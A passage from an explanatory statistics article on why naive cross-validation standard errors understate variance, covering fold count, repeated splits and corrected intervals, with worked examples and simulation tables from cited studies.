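The theorem also applies only to a single run of K-fold cross-validation. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) considers a scheme that takes every possible set of g + 1 observations, trains on g of them and tests on the other. In some cases the variance of this scheme has an unbiased estimator. The proof above relied on the lack of an unbiased estimate of μ². Here, two losses whose training and test observations don't overlap are independent, so their product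 has expected value μ². This requires at least 2(g + 1) observations. With 100 observations, each model can train on at most 49, so the score estimates the algorithm's error when it is trained on less than half of the data. Other ways around the theorem also need additional model fits or additional assumptions, and the corrected intervals discussed later use one or the other.

### Each observation counts twice

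The three covariances show how much variance is missing, but they don't explain what determines their size. The variance identity of O'Connell and Speiser does this by following each observation through its two roles. As a test case, it contributes its own held-out loss. As a training case, it changes the models that score the other observations. O'Connell and Speiser define an influence for each role:

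- The validation influence of an observation is its expected held-out loss, averaged over training sets. Some patients are hard to predict for any model. The variance of this influence across observations is $\sigma_V^2$.
- The training influence is the change in the fitted model's expected error when the observation is in the training set, multiplied by the training size m. It is positive for observations that make the model worse. Its variance is $\sigma_T^2$.

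The covariance of the two influences, $\gamma_0$, is positive if observations that are hard to predict also tend to make models worse.

In K-fold cross-validation, every observation has weight 1/n in both roles. This is obvious for testing, since each observation contributes one of n losses. In training, it belongs to K − 1 of the K training sets and shifts the error of each of those models by its training influence divided by m. Averaging over the K models gives a weight of (K − 1)/(Km), which is 1/n because m = n(K − 1)/K. The part of the score that depends on a single observation is therefore the sum of its two influences divided by n. The observations are independent, so the variances of these parts add up:

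$$\mathrm{var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma_0}{n}+\text{joint effects}.$$

The joint effects are the parts of the score that depend on two or more observations together. They are uncorrelated with the single-observation parts, and O'Connell and Speiser give an exact formula for them too, so the identity holds at every sample size. For many algorithms the joint effects shrink faster than 1/n, so the first fraction, which is the first-order variance, dominates in large samples. The number of folds affects the first-order variance only through the training size, which matters when choosing K.

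In large samples the squared naive standard error approaches $\sigma_V^2/n$. It omits $(\sigma_T^2+2\gamma_0)/n$, the combined first-order contribution of $a_2$ and $a_3$. Both terms shrink at the same rate, so collecting more data shortens the interval but doesn't bring its miscoverage any closer to 10%.

### When the missing terms vanish

The training terms disappear at first order if the algorithm minimises a smooth loss and the analyst scores the model with that same loss. With plenty of data, the fitted model is close to the best model in its class, where the expected loss is at its minimum and its slope is zero. A single training observation moves the model by a distance of order 1/m. A small move away from a minimum changes the expected loss in proportion to the square of the distance, so the change is of order 1/m². The training influence is m times this change, so it goes to zero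 as m grows.

The simplest model, which predicts every new measurement with the average of m old ones, shows how quickly this happens. Including a measurement y in the training set changes the expected squared error by $((y-\mu)^2-\sigma^2)/m^2$, where μ and σ² are now the mean and variance of the measurements. The training influence is thus 1/m of the variation in the validation influence. With 90 training observations, the training terms add about 2% to $\sigma_V^2$.

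The naive standard error should therefore work well for a logistic regression with a few features and many observations, fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by the log-loss, which maximum likelihood minimises. Many analysts report a different measure, such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome. The training terms then generally remain, unless the limiting model also minimises the reported loss, as it does for the Brier score if the logistic model is correct. The argument also requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't cover the misclassification rate.

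O'Connell and Speiser tested the identity in simulations with a kernel smoother, which predicts the outcome at a point as a weighted average of nearby outcomes. The smoother had two features and a fixed bandwidth, wide enough to flatten the true curve even with unlimited data, so the training terms could persist. The first-order constants for three measures of performance are below. The third, the AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

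| Measure | $\sigma_V^2$ | $\sigma_T^2$ | $2\gamma_0$ | Total | Naive standard error relative to the true one | How often a 90% interval would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7.81 | 1.55 | −4.25 | 5.11 | 1.24 | 4% |
| Brier score | 0.0137 | 0.0025 | 0.0086 | 0.0248 | 0.74 | 22% |
| AUC | 0.1841 | 0.0019 | −0.0115 | 0.1745 | 1.03 | 9% |

For the Brier score, the training terms make up 45% of the first-order variance. Most of this comes from the covariance of the two roles. With 250 observations and ten folds, it corresponds to correlations of only about 0.001 between losses in the same fold and 0.003 between losses in different folds. For squared error, the covariance is negative and the naive standard error is about a quarter too large, so the naive interval is not always too short.

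The opposite signs make sense for a smoother that flattens the curve. With a continuous outcome, the points with the largest errors tend to lie on the same side of the fitted curve as the true curve. In training, these points pull the fit towards the true curve, so high held-out loss goes with a better fit and the covariance is negative. With a binary outcome, flattening leaves the predicted probabilities too close to one half. The more likely outcome has a low held-out loss, and in training it pulls the predicted probability away from one half and towards the true value, so the covariance is positive.

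To check the identity, O'Connell and Speiser calculated all constants from their definitions and compared the predicted variances with those measured over 100,000 simulated datasets. They tested several ways of splitting the data, with 250, 500 and 1,000 observations. When the predictions included the joint effects of pairs, the measured variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the predicted one. Predictions from the first-order terms alone were off by up to 23%, mainly in the smaller samples with few folds. The close agreement with pairs included is strong evidence for the identity, but the figure of 45% applies to one deliberately flattened smoother. A model that fits the population well and is scored by its own training loss could have training terms close to zero.

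### What makes the variance large

The variance most often comes from having few observations. Even with independent losses, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of 8 percentage points with 25 observations, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400. In small samples the error bar is also unreliable, particularly if the loss has no upper limit. In Efron's example, which fits a fourth-degree polynomial to 20 points, one point contributes 40% of the leave-one-out score of 3.59. The naive standard error is at least 1.3, and most of it comes from the same point. Without that point, both the score and the error bar would have been much smaller.

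Many features relative to the number of observations increase the variance and also make the naive formula worse. For least squares with normal noise and leave-one-out, we can calculate both effects if every observation has the same pull p/n on its own prediction:

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar e)=\frac{2\sigma^4}{n(1-p/n)^3},\qquad \frac{a_1}{n}=\frac{2\sigma^4}{n(1-p/n)^2}.$$

With n observations and p features, the naive variance is about 1 − p/n times the true variance. For 100 observations and σ² = 1, the true and naive standard errors are 0.153 and 0.149 with five features, 0.20 and 0.18 with 20 features, and 0.40 and 0.28 with 50 features. With 50 features, the average correlation between two losses is 0.01, as in the worked example, and a 90% interval based on the naive standard error would miss the average error about 25% of the time.

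The training terms should vanish for least squares scored by squared error, and they do if p stays fixed while n grows. But if p grows in proportion to n, the fitted model never gets close enough to the best one for the argument about slopes to apply. Bates and colleagues likewise find it unclear how large-sample theory, which assumes stability, relates to cases like their sparse logistic regression.

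Unstable algorithms can have large covariances at any sample size. An example is one-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the outcome of the closest training point. If two observations are each other's nearest neighbours, leave-one-out predicts each from the other, so both have the same held-out loss, $(y_i-y_j)^2$. The score counts this loss twice, and the naive formula treats the two copies as independent. With one feature, about two-thirds of the observations belong to such a pair. If the noise is normal and the true curve is smooth, the variance of the score in large samples is about 1.96 times what the naive formula gives, and a 90% interval misses about 24% of the time.

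O'Connell and Speiser studied the same algorithm with five folds. Products of the noise in two different observations accounted for about 40% of the variance at sample sizes of 250, 1,000 and 4,000. No single observation accounts for these products, so they are joint effects, which for this algorithm do not shrink faster than 1/n. Intervals that left out their variance covered the target about 87% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that used the full variance had correct coverage at all three sample sizes, so the score's distribution was close enough to normal, and the undercoverage came from the omitted variance.

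Discontinuous losses add to the problem because a tiny change in a model can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The majority-class algorithm of Nachum and colleagues is an extreme case. Suppose an analyst runs leave-one-out on 100 observations from an evenly divided population, where this algorithm's true error is always 50%. The sample has an 8% chance of containing exactly 50 of each class. When it does, leaving out any observation puts its class in the minority, 49 to 50, so the model predicts the other class and all 100 predictions are wrong. The estimated error is 100%, and the naive standard error is zero because all the losses are equal.

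In all other samples the score equals the share of the smaller class, which averages about 46%, with a naive standard error of about 0.05. The score's true standard deviation is 0.15, three times as large. Nachum and colleagues identify the covariance between folds as the main source of error for this algorithm. A smooth version of the task has no such jump. If the algorithm predicted each class's share of its training data and the analyst used the Brier score, every held-out loss in the evenly divided sample would be (50/99)², or 0.255, and the fitted model's expected loss on new data would be 0.25.

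## Do more folds or more repetitions help?

An analyst with a fixed dataset can change the number of folds or repeat the whole procedure with new random folds. More folds mean larger training sets and therefore less bias, but the usual objection is that they also increase variance. In leave-one-out on 100 observations, any two models share 98 of their 99 training observations, so their errors should rise and fall together, and averaging such errors removes little noise. Nachum and colleagues list this concern about variance among the common rules of thumb for choosing the number of folds.

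### Overlapping training sets

O'Connell and Speiser prove that, under fairly mild conditions, increasing the number of folds, K, doesn't change the variance of the score in large samples. The models become more alike as K grows, but this is offset by a drop in another source of dependence, because fewer pairs of losses come from the same model.

The table gives the covariance of two losses in units of $\sigma_T^2/n$, where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of an observation's training influence. It omits the effect of each test observation on the other's model. That effect adds $2\gamma_0/n$ to the variance of the score for any number of folds.

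| Folds | Training data shared by two models | Covariance within a fold | Covariance between folds | Pairs in the same fold | Average covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 75% | 1.25 | 0.94 | 20% | 1 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.11 | 0.99 | 10% | 1 |
| n | nearly 100% | – | 1.00 | 0% | 1 |

With two folds, the training sets don't overlap, but half of all pairs of losses come from the same model. Each model is also trained on only half of the data, so one misleading observation distorts it more. As the number of folds K grows, each observation enters a larger share of the training sets but has less influence in each of them, and these two changes cancel exactly.

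The result requires the joint effects of several observations to shrink faster than 1/n. It also requires the influence of a single observation to approach the same limit for every K as the training sets grow. The second condition fails if the fit depends on the size of the full dataset. For example, an analyst might set a ridge penalty in proportion to n and use the same penalty on every training set. With two folds, the penalty per training observation is twice as large as intended, so the analyst is in effect testing a different algorithm.

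If the conditions hold, the number of folds affects only smaller terms, typically of order 1/n². Leave-one-out then has an advantage because it has no split noise. For a model that predicts every new measurement by the average of the old ones, O'Connell and Speiser's formulas give the following values for 100 normal measurements with variance 1.

| Folds | Sampling variance | Split noise | Standard deviation of the score |
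|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02102 | 0.00178 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.02071 | 0.00024 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.02065 | 0.00009 | 0.144 |
| 100 | 0.02061 | 0 | 0.144 |

Leave-one-out has the smallest variance, though ten-fold's is within 1% of it. O'Connell and Speiser prove that this order holds generally, up to terms smaller than 1/n², provided that sampling variance doesn't rise with the training size and joint effects are small enough. In their simulations with 250 observations, the variance of both the squared error and the Brier score fell as the number of folds rose from two to five, to ten, and then to leave-one-out.

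O'Connell and Speiser also ask how best to use a fixed number of model fits. One run with as many folds as possible does better than several runs with fewer folds, but this result further requires that two kinds of joint effect on the loss be negatively correlated or uncorrelated. The first is between a training measurement and a test measurement, and the second is between two training measurements. The average meets this condition. A training measurement on the same side of the mean as a test measurement lowers the loss on it, while two training measurements on the same side together pull the average away from the mean and raise the expected loss. They note that some algorithms violate the condition.

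None of this applies to the AUC, which compares pairs of one case and one control. Ordinary K-fold compares only pairs in the same fold, since their predictions must come from the same model. If 20 of 100 patients have a complication, there are 1,600 pairs, but ten-fold cross-validation with two cases and eight controls in each fold compares only 160. The random division determines which pairs are compared, and the resulting split noise grows with K. Leave-one-out compares no pairs, because each fold contains only one patient. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, five-fold gave a less variable AUC than ten-fold at every sample size.

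Paired K-fold fixes this by dividing cases and controls into folds separately and holding out every combination of a case fold and a control fold. It compares every case with every control once, but requires K² fits instead of K, or 100 instead of ten in this example.

### A majority vote on coin flips

Sampling variance can rise steeply with the training size, as it does for the majority-class algorithm of Nachum and colleagues. The algorithm's true error on fair coin-flip labels is always 50%. With 100 labels, its leave-one-out error estimate is 100% if the classes are exactly balanced, and otherwise equals the smaller class's share of the labels.

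Exact balance has probability 0.0796, and the score averages 0.457 in all other samples. The mean is therefore right:

$$0.0796\times 1+0.9204\times 0.457=0.50 .$$

For the variance, let X be the number of labels in the first class. The score misses 0.5 by 0.5 in a balanced sample and by |X − 50|/100 in any other, so

$$\mathrm{var}=\underbrace{0.0796\times 0.5^2}_{0.0199}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(X-50)^2\big]/100^2}_{0.0025}=0.0224 .$$

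The second term is the variance a fixed classifier would have on 100 fresh labels, or a standard deviation of 0.05. The balanced samples add eight times that variance, which raises the standard deviation to 0.15.

Fewer folds do much better here. Nachum and colleagues derive an exact formula for the covariance between folds, and the table's values follow from it. The last column gives the number of fresh test labels that would produce an equally precise estimate.

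| Folds | Standard deviation of the score | Equivalent fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.064 | 61 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 51 |
| 10 | 0.078 | 41 |
| 20 | 0.089 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.150 | 11 |

Leave-one-out has no split noise, so its entire variance of 0.0224 is sampling variance with 99 training labels. Ten-fold trains on 90 labels and has a total variance of 0.0061, so its sampling variance is at most 0.0061. Sampling variance therefore more than triples between 90 and 99 training labels, and the condition for leave-one-out to have the least variance fails.

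The conditions under which K does not matter also fail here. For any left-out label, the majority of the other 99 labels is equally likely to be either class, so no label is harder to predict than another. Every model has an error of 50%, so no label has any training influence. The first-order variance is therefore zero, and all of the variance comes from joint effects, which the theory assumes are small.

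Leave-one-out gets worse relative to fresh labels as the amount of data grows. With 10,000 labels, its standard deviation is 0.045, nine times the 0.005 that 10,000 fresh labels would give. The example is extreme, but the same will happen in a balanced population with any classifier that predicts the more common class when it finds no signal in its features. Stratified folds, which keep the class shares equal across folds, can prevent this, but leave-one-out can't use them because each of its folds holds only one example.

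Nachum and colleagues derive a general lower bound from this example. For every learning algorithm that minimises training error, they state that

$$\min_{k\mid n}\ \max_{\mathcal D}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat L^{(k)}_{\mathrm{CV}}-L_{\mathcal D}\big)^2\Big]=\Omega\big(\sqrt{k}/n\big),$$

where k is the number of folds, $\mathcal D$ the population, $\hat L^{(k)}_{\mathrm{CV}}$ the score and $L_{\mathcal D}$ the true error of the model fitted to all n observations. The symbol Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". The proof uses a population in which all cases have identical features and coin-flip labels. An algorithm that minimises training error must then predict the majority label.

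As written, the bound has k on the right although the left side is already minimised over k. It makes sense if it applies to each number of folds k separately, so that the expected squared miss in the worst population is at least of order √k/n. This is 1/√n for leave-one-out and 1/n for a small fixed number of folds. Testing on n fresh observations would achieve order 1/n, and Nachum and colleagues show that three-fold cross-validation also does so for the majority vote. They also construct artificial algorithms for which the expected squared miss is of order k/n, so cross-validation is no better, up to a constant, than testing on a single fold.

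The bound applies to the worst-case population, and for some other problems using few folds gives a less accurate estimate. Nachum and colleagues also study an algorithm that learns linear rules over a finite field. In the simplest version, each label shows whether an unknown subset of binary features contains an odd or even number of ones, and the algorithm picks at random among the rules that fit its training data. With 95 features and 100 observations, the model fitted to all the data matches the true rule exactly in about 98% of datasets. Ten-fold cross-validation trains each model on only 90 observations, too few to determine the rule, and estimates an error of about 48%. The leave-one-out estimate is less than 2% on average.

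### Repeating the splits

Repetition reduces only the split noise. For K-fold cross-validation repeated R times, O'Connell and Speiser's formula for the variance is

$$\mathrm{var}=\text{sampling variance}+\frac{\text{split noise of one run}}{R}.$$

At any sample size, the variance of repeated ten-fold cross-validation approaches exactly the sampling variance for training on 90% of the data, and no number of repetitions takes it lower. Repetition helps little for a stable algorithm, because the first run already tests every observation once. It helps more when joint effects are as large as the first-order terms, as in one-nearest-neighbour regression, because the noise from a single random split can then be a sizeable part of the variance.

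The formula also shows why the spread of the scores over repetitions is not a standard error. In the example with 100 measurements and their average, ten-fold scores from different random divisions of one sample have a standard deviation of about 0.009, while the score's true standard deviation is 0.144. An analyst who ran 100 repetitions and divided their spread by √100, as if they were independent samples, would report a standard error of 0.0009, about 150 times too small. With leave-one-out, the spread would be zero.

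Random splits carry extra noise because they test some observations more often than others. Take ten random splits that each hold out 10 of 100 patients. On average they test each patient once, as ten-fold does, but they never test about 35% of the patients and test about 26% of them more than once. For S independent splits with a test share of t, O'Connell and Speiser find that this imbalance adds

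$$\frac{1}{nS}\Big(\frac{1-t}{t}\,\sigma_V^2+\frac{t}{1-t}\,\sigma_T^2-2\gamma_0\Big)$$

to the first-order variance, where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of an observation's validation influence. If the training terms are zero, ten splits with t = 0.1 have 1.9 times the variance of ten-fold. At an error rate of 20%, the standard error rises from 0.040 to 0.055 for the same ten model fits. With 200 splits the excess variance falls to 4.5%.

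Bootstrap splits have the same problem. Each split trains the model on n observations drawn with replacement and tests it on those not drawn, about 37% of the data. How often an observation is tested varies, and so does the number of copies of it in each training set. In the formula, the coefficient of $\sigma_T^2$ rises from 0.58 to 1.

K-fold has a smaller imbalance of its own, because some pairs of observations share a fold and others don't. An analyst could choose the partitions so that every pair shares a fold equally often. With 100 observations and ten folds, this takes at least 110 model fits, compared with 100 for leave-one-out.

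### How much more splitting gains over a single split

Many studies use a single hold-out set. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, cite an analysis of systematic reviews covering 10,963 healthcare studies of machine learning, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used cross-validation. They recommend splitting repeatedly, and they measure the benefit by what they call the sample gain. They compute it as follows:

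1. Draw a dataset and split it at random K times into training and test sets of fixed sizes, fitting a model to each training set.
2. Subtract each model's true error, measured on a very large separate set, from its test score. Average the K differences.
3. Repeat this for many datasets to find the variance of the average difference.
4. Find how large the test set of a single split would have to be to give the same variance. The sample gain is that size divided by the actual test size.

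A gain of 5 means that K splits are as precise, by this measure, as one split with five times as many test observations.

In their main simulation, Eve and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 observations and scored it on about 250. After 200 splits, the gain was 4.8 for ridge regression, 4.9 for an average of many randomised decision trees, about 10 for a small neural network, and 15 for ridge regression on 50 randomly drawn transformations of the features. On real data, they trained image classifiers on scans of lymph nodes and language models on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and the gains reached about 11 after 20 splits. In simulations with only 5 to 100 labels, the gain was still rising after 20 splits for every algorithm they tried.

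Testing on all of the data instead of a fifth of it should give a gain of about 5. If the losses on an observation were the same under every model, the gain after K random splits would be K/(1 + (K − 1)t), where t is again the test share. With t = 0.2, the gain would be 2.8 after five splits, 4.2 after 20 and 4.9 after 200, close to the measured values for ridge regression. Much of the rise after the fifth split thus comes from evening out how often each observation is tested. A single five-fold run tests every observation once, so it should come close to a gain of 5 with only five fits.

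The larger gains come instead from averaging over many models. A gain of 15 corresponds to 3,750 test observations, three times as many as the whole dataset contains. This is possible because each loss depends on both the observation and the particular model. A single split tests only one model, so that model's peculiarities affect every loss, however large the test set. Cross-validation averages the loss on each observation over many models, which removes much of this noise. Eve and colleagues found comparable results with repeated five-fold cross-validation, so the large gains don't depend on using independent random splits.

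Retraining on one fixed split with new random seeds, a common practice with neural networks, is less effective. It averages out the noise from the seeds but always tests on the same observations, and it has no effect if the algorithm has no internal randomness.

To predict whether further splits are worth their cost, Eve and colleagues propose a statistic called the redundancy. For two splits, the analyst takes the observations that both held out and computes the correlation between the two models' losses on them. The redundancy ω is the average of this correlation over all pairs of splits, multiplied by t. The expected gain is then roughly

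$$G_K\approx\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}.$$

With t = 0.2, a correlation of 1 limits the gain to 5, and a correlation of 0.5 limits it to 10. Across 663 simulated configurations, the redundancy after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain after 20 splits. These values are averages over several runs, but an analyst has only one run. In single runs on 243 further configurations, redundancy had a correlation of −0.65 with the logarithm of the gain after 200 splits when measured after three splits, and −0.73 when measured after five. No run in the top third of redundancy reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits. High redundancy is therefore a good reason to stop, but low redundancy doesn't guarantee a large gain. Calculating redundancy requires a loss for each observation, so it doesn't work for the AUC.

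The sample gain leaves out training instability, Eve and colleagues' term for how much the models' true error varies between training sets, because Step 2 subtracts each model's true error. The gain therefore describes how precisely the score estimates the average error of the K fitted models. Those models all come from one dataset, so if it is misleading, they all predict worse than usual. Eve and colleagues note that this shared quality accounts for most of the covariance between raw scores from different splits.

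This is why their optimism is compatible with the limits on repetition. In large samples, they leave out the same $(\sigma_T^2+2\gamma_0)/n$ that the naive standard error misses. This term can be a large share of the variance, and more splits cannot reduce it. So a gain of 15 doesn't bring the score as close to Err, the algorithm's average error, as 15 times the data would. The gain can also stay well below 5. For the majority vote, whose models all have the same true error, five-fold cross-validation on 100 labels is equivalent to 51 fresh labels, a gain of about 2.5 over a test set of 20.

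One of the image classifiers came close to that case. It learned so little that it often gave nearly the same output for every image, and its score varied with the class shares of the test set. Stratifying the splits halved the variance of its accuracy on a single split but made almost no difference for the three networks that did learn.

Repeated splitting can also change which of two algorithms appears more accurate. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews at a time. BERT had slightly higher average accuracy, but XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split runs, even with extra test data. XLM-RoBERTa's average was lower because it sometimes failed to learn. A single split usually misses these failures, however large the test set, because it tests only one training run of each model.

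With 20 splits, cross-validation ranked BERT first in 56% of 50 runs, up from 24% with a single split, but it still failed to do so in 44%. Ranking BERT first is also right only for someone who cares about average accuracy. Someone who can detect and restart failed training runs may reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa. Significance tests within a single cross-validation run on one dataset detected such differences far less often than the scores ranked the algorithms correctly, and adding splits did not change this.

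## Which corrected intervals work, and what do they cover?

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that one run of K-fold cross-validation can't provide an estimate of its own variance that is unbiased for every distribution. A corrected interval therefore has to either assume something about the covariances that the naive standard error leaves out or fit more models to estimate them. The methods also estimate different errors, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong. The table lists which error each method estimates and how much computation it needs with ten folds.

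| Method | Target | Model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Naive interval | Average error of the ten fold models | 10 |
| Correction for overlapping splits | Average error | 10 |
| Interval NCV | Error of the fitted model | 20,000 |
| Leave-one-out on half-samples | Average error | Many full runs of leave-one-out |
| Bootstrap of the whole procedure | Average error | One per split of each bootstrap dataset |

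"Average error" here means Err at the training size that the method uses, which is slightly smaller than n.

### A correction for overlapping splits

The cheapest correction changes one number in the formula. Suppose an analyst splits the data S times into n_train training and n_test test observations and records S test scores with sample variance s². If the scores were independent, their average would have variance s²/S. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, replace 1/S with a larger factor:

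$$\widehat{\mathrm{var}}=\Big(\frac1S+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)s^2 .$$

With ten 90/10 splits, the correction raises the factor from 0.100 to 0.211, which makes the standard error 1.45 times as large. With 100 such splits, the corrected standard error is 3.5 times the uncorrected one, because the second term doesn't shrink as the analyst adds splits. For the same reason, repetition alone can't make the corrected interval arbitrarily narrow.

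The extra term comes from the correlation between scores. If each score has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, then

$$\mathrm{var}(\text{average})=v\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{S}\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2]=v(1-\rho),$$

and the first is 1/S + ρ/(1 − ρ) times the second. The correction is therefore exact if ρ equals the test share, n_test/(n_test + n_train). Two randomly drawn splits have exactly this correlation if the training data don't affect the losses, for instance because the algorithm always returns the same model. The scores are then correlated only through the observations that both splits happen to test.

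For real algorithms, the training data do matter, and the correction mostly misses their effect. The variance identity of O'Connell and Speiser shows how much. As before, σ_V² and σ_T² are the variances of an observation's validation and training influences, and γ₀ is their covariance. With a test share of 10% and many random splits, the correction estimates approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+0.01\,\sigma_T^2-0.11\,(2\gamma_0)}{n}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma_0}{n}.$$

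This is close to what the naive standard error estimates. For the kernel smoother evaluated with the Brier score, the corrected standard error would be 0.72 times the true one, while the naive one is 0.74 times.

With ten folds, which have no test observations in common, the correction roughly doubles the naive variance for every algorithm. In the example with 100 patients, a 20% error rate and a correlation of 0.01 between losses, it gives a standard error of 0.058, close to the true value of 0.056. But for an algorithm that ignores its training data, the corrected standard error would be 45% too large. In the sparse logistic example, where the naive variance is too small by a factor of 2.65, a corrected 90% interval would still miss about 14% of the time. Bates and colleagues object that such formulas use only the sample size and moments of the errors, and so don't address the covariance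 that causes the problem.

Researchers mostly use the correction to compare two algorithms on the same splits. The corrected t-test takes the S differences between their scores, with mean $\bar d$ and sample variance $s_d^2$, and computes

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\big(1/S+n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}\big)\,s_d^2}},$$

which the analyst compares with a t distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose ten 90/10 splits give an average difference of 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 2.5. The uncorrected t is 2.53, above the 5% threshold of 2.26, and the corrected t is 1.74, below it. Weka's *PairedStatsCorrected*, a class in an open-source machine-learning package, implements this test and takes the ratio of test to training size as an input. According to the working-paper version of *Inference for the Generalization Error*, tests based on the new variance estimates had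 good power in simulations and didn't tend to reject too often, as other tests of the time did.

One of those other tests was the 5×2 test, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich proposed in 1998. It runs two-fold cross-validation five times and records the difference between the two algorithms' error rates on every fold. Half the squared gap between the two differences in a run estimates their variance. The test divides the first difference by the square root of the average of the five estimates and compares the result with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The two training sets in each run don't overlap, which removes one source of dependence. But each model trains on only half the data, and the numerator uses only one of the ten differences.

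Another early idea was to split the data in half and run cross-validation within each half, which gives two scores from separate data. Bates and colleagues expect standard errors from such schemes to be much too large in most cases, because every model trains on less than half of the sample.

### Estimating the miss directly

Bates and colleagues estimate how far a cross-validation score typically lies from Err_XY by repeatedly holding out part of the dataset, running cross-validation on the rest, and comparing that score with the model's error on the held-out part. They call their method nested cross-validation, but many people also use that name for a tuning loop, in which an inner cross-validation chooses settings. We call the method interval NCV here to avoid confusion.

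Set one fold aside and treat the rest as if it were the entire dataset. Cross-validation on the rest gives an inner score, $\hat E$. A model fitted to all of the rest has some unknown true error E, and its average loss on the fold set aside is $\bar e_{\text{out}}$. The quantity of interest is the expected squared miss of the inner score, $\mathbb{E}[(\hat E-E)^2]$. The analyst can't observe E, but can observe the gap between $\hat E$ and $\bar e_{\text{out}}$, and

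$$\hat E-\bar e_{\text{out}}=(\hat E-E)-(\bar e_{\text{out}}-E).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a product. For given training data, the first bracket is a fixed number. The second bracket averages zero, because the outer fold consists of fresh observations for this model. The product therefore has expected value zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E-E)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E-\bar e_{\text{out}})^2\big]}_{\text{squared gap}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e_{\text{out}}-E)^2\big]}_{\text{noise of the outer fold}} .$$

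The analyst can estimate both terms on the right without bias. The outer losses are independent for a given model, so their sample variance divided by the number of losses estimates the noise. The identity holds for any algorithm, stable or not, and any sample size.

Interval NCV applies it as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into K folds.
2. Set fold k aside and run (K−1)-fold cross-validation on the other folds to get the inner score.
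3. Fit a model to all the other folds together and record its losses on fold k.
4. Record the squared gap between the inner score and the average outer loss. Also record the variance of the outer losses divided by the size of the fold.
5. Do this for every fold, then repeat everything with new random folds, 200 times in the experiments of Bates and colleagues.
6. Subtract the average noise from the average squared gap to get the estimated squared miss. The average of all inner scores is the estimate of error.

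The method needs many repetitions because it subtracts one large, noisy number from another. With 100 patients, ten folds and a 20% error rate, the variance of an outer fold's error rate is 0.16/10 = 0.016. If the cross-validation score typically misses the true error by about 0.06, its squared miss is about 0.004, and the squared gap between the score and the fold's error rate averages about 0.020. Misestimating that average by 20% would produce an error as large as the squared miss itself, and a single squared gap has a standard deviation of roughly 0.028. Bates and colleagues needed around 200 repetitions for a stable result. Even then, all repetitions use the same 100 patients, so they can't average out the error due to which patients were sampled.

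The raw estimate of cross-validation's mean squared error needs several adjustments, including one for sample size. The inner cross-validation uses K − 1 folds and only n(K − 1)/K observations, so the estimate is unbiased for the mean squared error of that smaller procedure. Bates and colleagues multiply it by (K − 1)/K to approximate the mean squared error at the full sample size, but the rescaled estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

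Interval NCV also restricts the standard error to plausible values. The lower limit is the naive standard error, which would be right if all n losses were independent. The upper limit is √K times as large, as if the data contained only n/K independent losses. Without these limits, the estimated squared miss could be negative. But because of the lower limit, interval NCV can't narrow a naive interval that is too wide, such as the one for the kernel smoother scored by squared error.

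The inner models train on only 80% of the data when K = 10, since one fold is set aside for the outer test and another for the inner one. Their average error is therefore usually too high. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90%, so the difference between the two scores shows how much the additional 10% helps. If the error follows the form a + b/n, going from 90% to 100% helps 0.8 times as much again. In general, the estimated bias is

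$$\widehat{\text{bias}}=\Big(1+\frac{K-2}{K}\Big)\big(\mathrm{NCV}-\mathrm{CV}\big),$$

where NCV is the average inner score and CV the ordinary one. Subtracting the bias gives the centre of the interval. The assumed form suits models with a fixed, modest number of features, but may not suit sparse ones. In one sparse logistic simulation with an average error of 25.6%, the corrected estimate averaged 28.6%, further off than the ordinary score of 27.5%.

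For misclassification, Bates and colleagues transform the error rate to $\arcsin\sqrt{\bar e}$, whose variance hardly depends on the true rate. They build the interval on that scale, widen it by the ratio of the new standard error to the naive one, and transform it back. For 20 errors in 100 cases, the naive 90% interval runs from 13.9% to 27.0%. If the standard error from interval NCV were 1.5 times as large and the centre stayed at 20%, the interval would run from 11.1% to 30.7%.

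### How well interval NCV does

The table shows how often 90% intervals missed Err_XY in experiments by Bates and colleagues, who used simulations for the logistic and lasso rows. For the last four rows, they drew small samples from real datasets and used the remaining observations to measure the true error.

| Task | n | Features | Naive interval misses | Interval NCV misses | Width relative to naive |
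|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, best possible error 33% | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Logistic, best possible error 23% | 100 | 20 | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| Sparse logistic | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Sparse logistic | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Sparse logistic, correlated features | 90 | 1,000 | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
| Lasso regression | 50 | 500 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Lasso regression | 100 | 500 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
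| Crime rates of US communities | 50 | 99 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates of US communities | 100 | 99 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
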